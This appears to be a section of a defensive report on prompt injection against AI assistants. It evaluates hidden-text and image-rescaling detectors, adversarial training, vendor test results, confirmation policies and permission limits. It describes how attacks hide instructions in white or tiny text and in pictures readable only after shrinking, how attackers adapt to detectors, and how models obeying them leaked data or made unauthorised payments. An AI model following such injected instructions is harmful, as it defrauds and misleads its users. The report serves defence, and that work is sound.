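Kim and colleagues set the detector's thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested it on another. When they knew the attack method, the detector missed 0.2% of altered images and wrongly rejected 0.0% of harmless ones. When they did not, it missed 0.3% and wrongly rejected 0.1%. It took less than 174 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer.

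These are excellent results, but both describe what the defender knew about the attack. They do not show how well the detector would work against an attacker who had studied it, because Kim and colleagues made the altered images with code that Xiao and colleagues had released before the detector existed.

Even an error rate of 0.1% can be a problem. If one picture in 10,000 were altered, the detector would reject about ten harmless pictures for each altered one it caught.

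The detector would probably also miss Zhao and colleagues' pictures, because the broad letters in them are already present in the large picture. Shrinking and enlarging such a picture blurs it, as it would any detailed scene, but does not turn it into a different picture.

#### PhantomLint

Murray's PhantomLint looks for hidden instructions in PDF files and web pages. It checks for both suspicious phrases and hidden text, in two stages, because a search for phrases alone would flag any article about prompt injection, and many harmless documents contain hidden text.

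PhantomLint divides the document into blocks of text and compares each block with a list of ten typical phrases, such as requests for a positive review. It compares numerical representations of meaning, so the wording does not have to match exactly. If a block looks suspicious, PhantomLint renders that part of the page as an image and runs text recognition on it. It raises an alarm only if the suspicious words are in the stored text but missing from the image.

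PhantomLint's approach does not depend on how the text was hidden, because the recognition program does not find white letters, tiny letters or letters behind a picture. The program could read almost-white letters on a white page that a person would miss, so Murray designed PhantomLint to blur areas of low contrast first.

Murray tested it on 3,402 documents.

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
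| Artificial documents, covering nine ways to hide text | 26 | found all 26 instructions |
| Real documents with a hidden instruction | 113 | found all 113 |
| Real documents with a visible instruction | 6 | no false alarms |
| Papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference | 3,257 | 3 false alarms (0.092%) |

The test on real documents, in which PhantomLint achieved a perfect score, favoured instructions that it was built to recognise. Murray found most of the documents by searching Google for phrases known from earlier hidden instructions, and several of those phrases closely resemble entries in PhantomLint's own list. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well PhantomLint detects unusual wording, such as the hidden text in Gibney's email, which mostly supplied a false amount and date. A developer can extend the list or plug in another detector, but an attacker can also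 choose new words.

Murray chose the conference papers because the organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but all three of PhantomLint's alarms were false. Either the authors had already removed the instructions, or PhantomLint missed them.

PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for all the papers. That is acceptable for a conference that checks each submission once, but slow for a mail program that has to summarise a message while the user waits, although emails are shorter than papers and would take less time. Murray's real documents included only one email, and its instruction was visible, so the error rates for email are unknown.

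#### ScaleGuard

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a detector called ScaleGuard in the same paper that described pictures with text that models read only after the pictures are shrunk. They first tested five general treatments on 100 of these pictures with the open model Qwen2.5-VL. Without treatment, 68% of the attacks succeeded.

| Treatment | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Area averaging | 67% |
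| Median filter, which removes isolated odd pixels | 67% |
| Slight blur | 67% |
| JPEG compression, then area averaging | 69% |
| Covering random parts of the picture | 68% |

None of these differences is larger than chance would produce, probably because most of the treatments affect only fine detail.

ScaleGuard has a model read a picture once at 512 pixels and then in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with each of three resampling methods. It rejects the picture if text that was absent from the large version keeps appearing in the small ones. Ordinary writing becomes harder to read as a picture shrinks, so a photo of a street sign should not be rejected.

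Zhao and colleagues set ScaleGuard's thresholds using 30 attack pictures and 30 clean ones, then tested it on pictures with different backgrounds. In a second test, they let the attacker use ScaleGuard to find eight pictures it had missed, and retrained the picture generator on those eight.

| | First test | After the attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded without ScaleGuard | 43 of 70 (61.4%) | 17 of 40 (42.5%) |
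| Attacks that succeeded with ScaleGuard | 17 of 70 (24.3%) | 6 of 40 (15.0%) |
| Attack pictures rejected | 28 of 70 (40.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Clean pictures rejected | 0 of 70 | 0 of 40 |

The new pictures got past ScaleGuard more often but were worse at making the model read the hidden text, so the 15.0% does not mean that ScaleGuard worked better against an adapted attacker. Of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, ScaleGuard stopped 60% in the first test and 65% in the second. One round of retraining on eight pictures is a mild form of adaptation, and a patient attacker could go through many rounds.

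The success rates also depend heavily on the judge. The main judge was a language model that could give half marks, which counted as successes. Under a stricter judge that required an exact match, the attack succeeded in only 15.7% of cases in the first test, and ScaleGuard reduced this to 5.7%. In the second test the rate fell from 17.5% to 7.5%, or from seven pictures to three, which could be due to chance.

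The detector rejected none of the clean pictures, which is encouraging, but the samples were small. A detector that wrongly rejected 4% of clean pictures would have about a 6% chance of accepting all 70. The 40 clean pictures in the second test add little evidence, because they used four of the same seven background descriptions.

The main drawback is that the defence reads each picture ten times. Zhao and colleagues do not report how long these readings take, but the extra computation would be noticeable for a service that handles millions of pictures a day. A company that knows exactly how its own product shrinks images could manage with two readings, one of the original and one of the version the model receives.

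ScaleGuard may also miss the kind of picture Trail of Bits used. Those pictures were made for one resampling method and one size, so the hidden words might appear in only one or two of the nine small versions, too few to count as consistent. Zhao and colleagues tested ScaleGuard only on their own type of picture.

### Making models less likely to obey

If an instruction reaches the model despite these measures, the model can still ignore it. Developers try to make it do so by telling it which text comes from outsiders and training it to resist such instructions.

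#### Marking outside text

In 2024, Hines and colleagues proposed spotlighting, the marking method used in the LLMail-Inject contest. It is easy to add because it changes only how the software assembles the model's input. But about half the teams that faced it in one of the contest's scenarios eventually got past it. Ye and colleagues found that models respond to the style of a text more than to its label, which may explain why marking alone is weak.

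In Gemini, Google uses a related method that it calls "security thought reinforcement". The software surrounds outside content with reminders to do what the user asked and ignore any other instructions, according to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025).

#### Training against attacks

Developers can also train a model on attacks. An automated attacker writes injected instructions, and the developer trains the model to carry out the user's request anyway. The attacker then looks for new instructions that work against the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

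Google trained Gemini 2.5 in this way, according to SecurityWeek. Attacks that adapted to the defences of the earlier Gemini 2.0 did better than fixed ones in 16 of 24 cases, which gave Google good reason to keep the attacker learning. Adaptive attackers have weakened many published defences, so tests that use only fixed attacks tend to overstate a defence's strength.

OpenAI built a separate model to play the attacker (*GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI said it did so because people could not find weaknesses fast enough and because its latest models already scored close to the maximum on the usual tests.

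#### What the developers report

Developers publish safety test results in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections from OpenAI's automated attacker, up from 96.23%. Failures fell from about 1 in 27 attempts to about 1 in 480.

OpenAI also had the security company Gray Swan test the model with 1,810 selected attacks. Over 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At the per-attempt success rate in OpenAI's own test, the figure would have been about 3%. Gray Swan's attacks were evidently harder to resist, and their results probably better indicate how the model would perform against a skilled attacker. OpenAI has since released newer models, covered in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

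Anthropic stated in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 for resistance to prompt injection, and a commentary on that model's system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, concluded that resistance to indirect injection had improved.

A model's resistance can vary greatly with the task. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported in February 2026. When it operated a computer through its screen without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts, so the model must have been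 easy to attack in some situations and very hard to attack in others.

Google wrote in June 2025 that its training had significantly improved Gemini 2.5's resistance, but gave no success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to attack in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. The training may still have helped, since the contest did not include a version without it. Neither result shows how well Gemini 4, a much newer model, resists.

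#### Hidden text and images in these tests

None of these figures is specific to hidden text or to images that change when software shrinks them. OpenAI says its prompt injection tests cover coding, tool use and computer use, but does not mention either kind of concealment in that description. Models that operate a computer usually work from screenshots, so some of the injected instructions probably reached the model as images, but a user looking at the same screen could presumably have read them.

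This omission matters less for most hidden email text, because hidden and visible text reach the model in the same form once an assistant's software strips the styling. A test with visible instructions is therefore a fair guide there. It is a poorer guide to tag characters, which a model may fail to decode, and to shrunken pictures, where the model must first make out the words.

### Limiting the consequences

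The remaining defences are designed for a model that will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. Google argues for combining defences that depend on a model's judgement with fixed controls that do not. Fixed controls matter because an instruction that misleads the model does not necessarily affect the rest of the software.

#### Google's layers

In June 2025 Google described five safeguards it had built into Gemini in addition to the training. A month later, Kev Breen repeated the attack, and the false warning about a stolen password still appeared in a Gmail summary.

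| Safeguard | What it does | Could it have stopped the false warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | detect malicious instructions in emails and files, and leave out the affected content or block the answer | yes, but Google was still introducing them |
| Reminders | tell the model to keep to the user's request | yes, if the model had heeded them |
| Link removal | blocks external images and replaces suspicious links with a notice | no, the warning gave a phone number |
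| Confirmation | asks the user before risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event | no, Gemini only wrote a summary |
| Notices | tell the user that Gemini has stopped an attack | only if another safeguard had caught it |

The two fixed controls, link removal and confirmation, did not apply because the attack needed neither a link nor an action. The remaining safeguards rely on a model to recognise the attack. Gemini mentioned the hidden warning at the start of its answer to Breen, so one of them may have partly worked.

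The same controls are strong against other attacks. Blocking external images, for example, prevents an automatic leak like EchoLeak's, even if the model fully follows the attacker's instructions. The drawback is small. Gemini's answers cannot include external images and may lose a harmless link that looks suspicious.

#### Asking the user first

Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be a design in which text in an image cannot start a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval. The calendar leak from Gemini CLI happened without such approval.

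OpenAI tested a softer form of this defence, a written policy that tells the model when to stop and ask for approval. It ran the tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The table gives the share of cases that ended in an unintended outcome.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
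|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal, especially with payments, but made little difference to GPT-6 Astra, which was already more careful. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks.

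These tests measured mistakes more than attacks. The difference matters because the policy works only if the model follows it, and a model that is following an attacker's instruction might not follow the policy. A program outside the model that holds every outgoing email until the user clicks a button does not have this weakness.

Asking users to confirm actions takes up their time and works only if they read the request. Someone who has to approve dozens of harmless actions a day may start approving them without reading. Google asks for confirmation only for certain risky actions, which keeps the requests rare but requires the company to predict which actions are risky.

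#### Narrow permissions and checked answers

Gibney advises giving an assistant only the access it needs. An assistant that summarises email does not need to send any, and without that ability it could not have forwarded the fake invoices that Sublime found, even within the company. But users increasingly want assistants that answer mail and make purchases, and those need wide permissions.

Permissions do not protect against a false summary. Gibney suggests treating the model's answer as untrusted and checking it against the source. For example, a program could raise an alarm if any amount or date in the summary is missing from the displayed email. This would have caught the false amount in Gibney's test. The program must check the displayed text because the stored text also contained the false amount.

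### If models also obey visible instructions

Defences that make what the model reads match what the user sees have a serious limitation. Models also obey visible instructions, as EchoLeak, the Fellou browser and some winning entries in the LLMail-Inject contest showed, so a company could remove every hidden word from its emails and still lose data.

Making sure that the model and the user see the same content does not solve prompt injection. A company that can afford only one measure should probably restrict what its assistant can do, since that limits the damage from both hidden and visible instructions.

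Matching what the model reads to what the user sees still restricts what an attacker can ask for and how bluntly, because the wording has to seem harmless to a person while controlling the model. Gibney's hidden passage would have alarmed any accountant who opened the email if it had been in visible type. The EchoLeak email shows that wording can meet both requirements.

Other defences also work better when users can see everything the model reads. A user who doubts a summary can check it against the email, which is impossible when the relevant words are invisible. Software that compares summaries with the displayed email becomes more reliable, and an employee investigating a suspicious payment can see what the assistant read.

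These benefits depend on somebody looking at the content. When an agent handles a mailbox overnight without supervision, a visible instruction is almost as likely to go unnoticed as an invisible one. Making the model's version match the user's then helps mainly with the investigation afterwards, and most of the protection has to come from limits on the agent's permissions.
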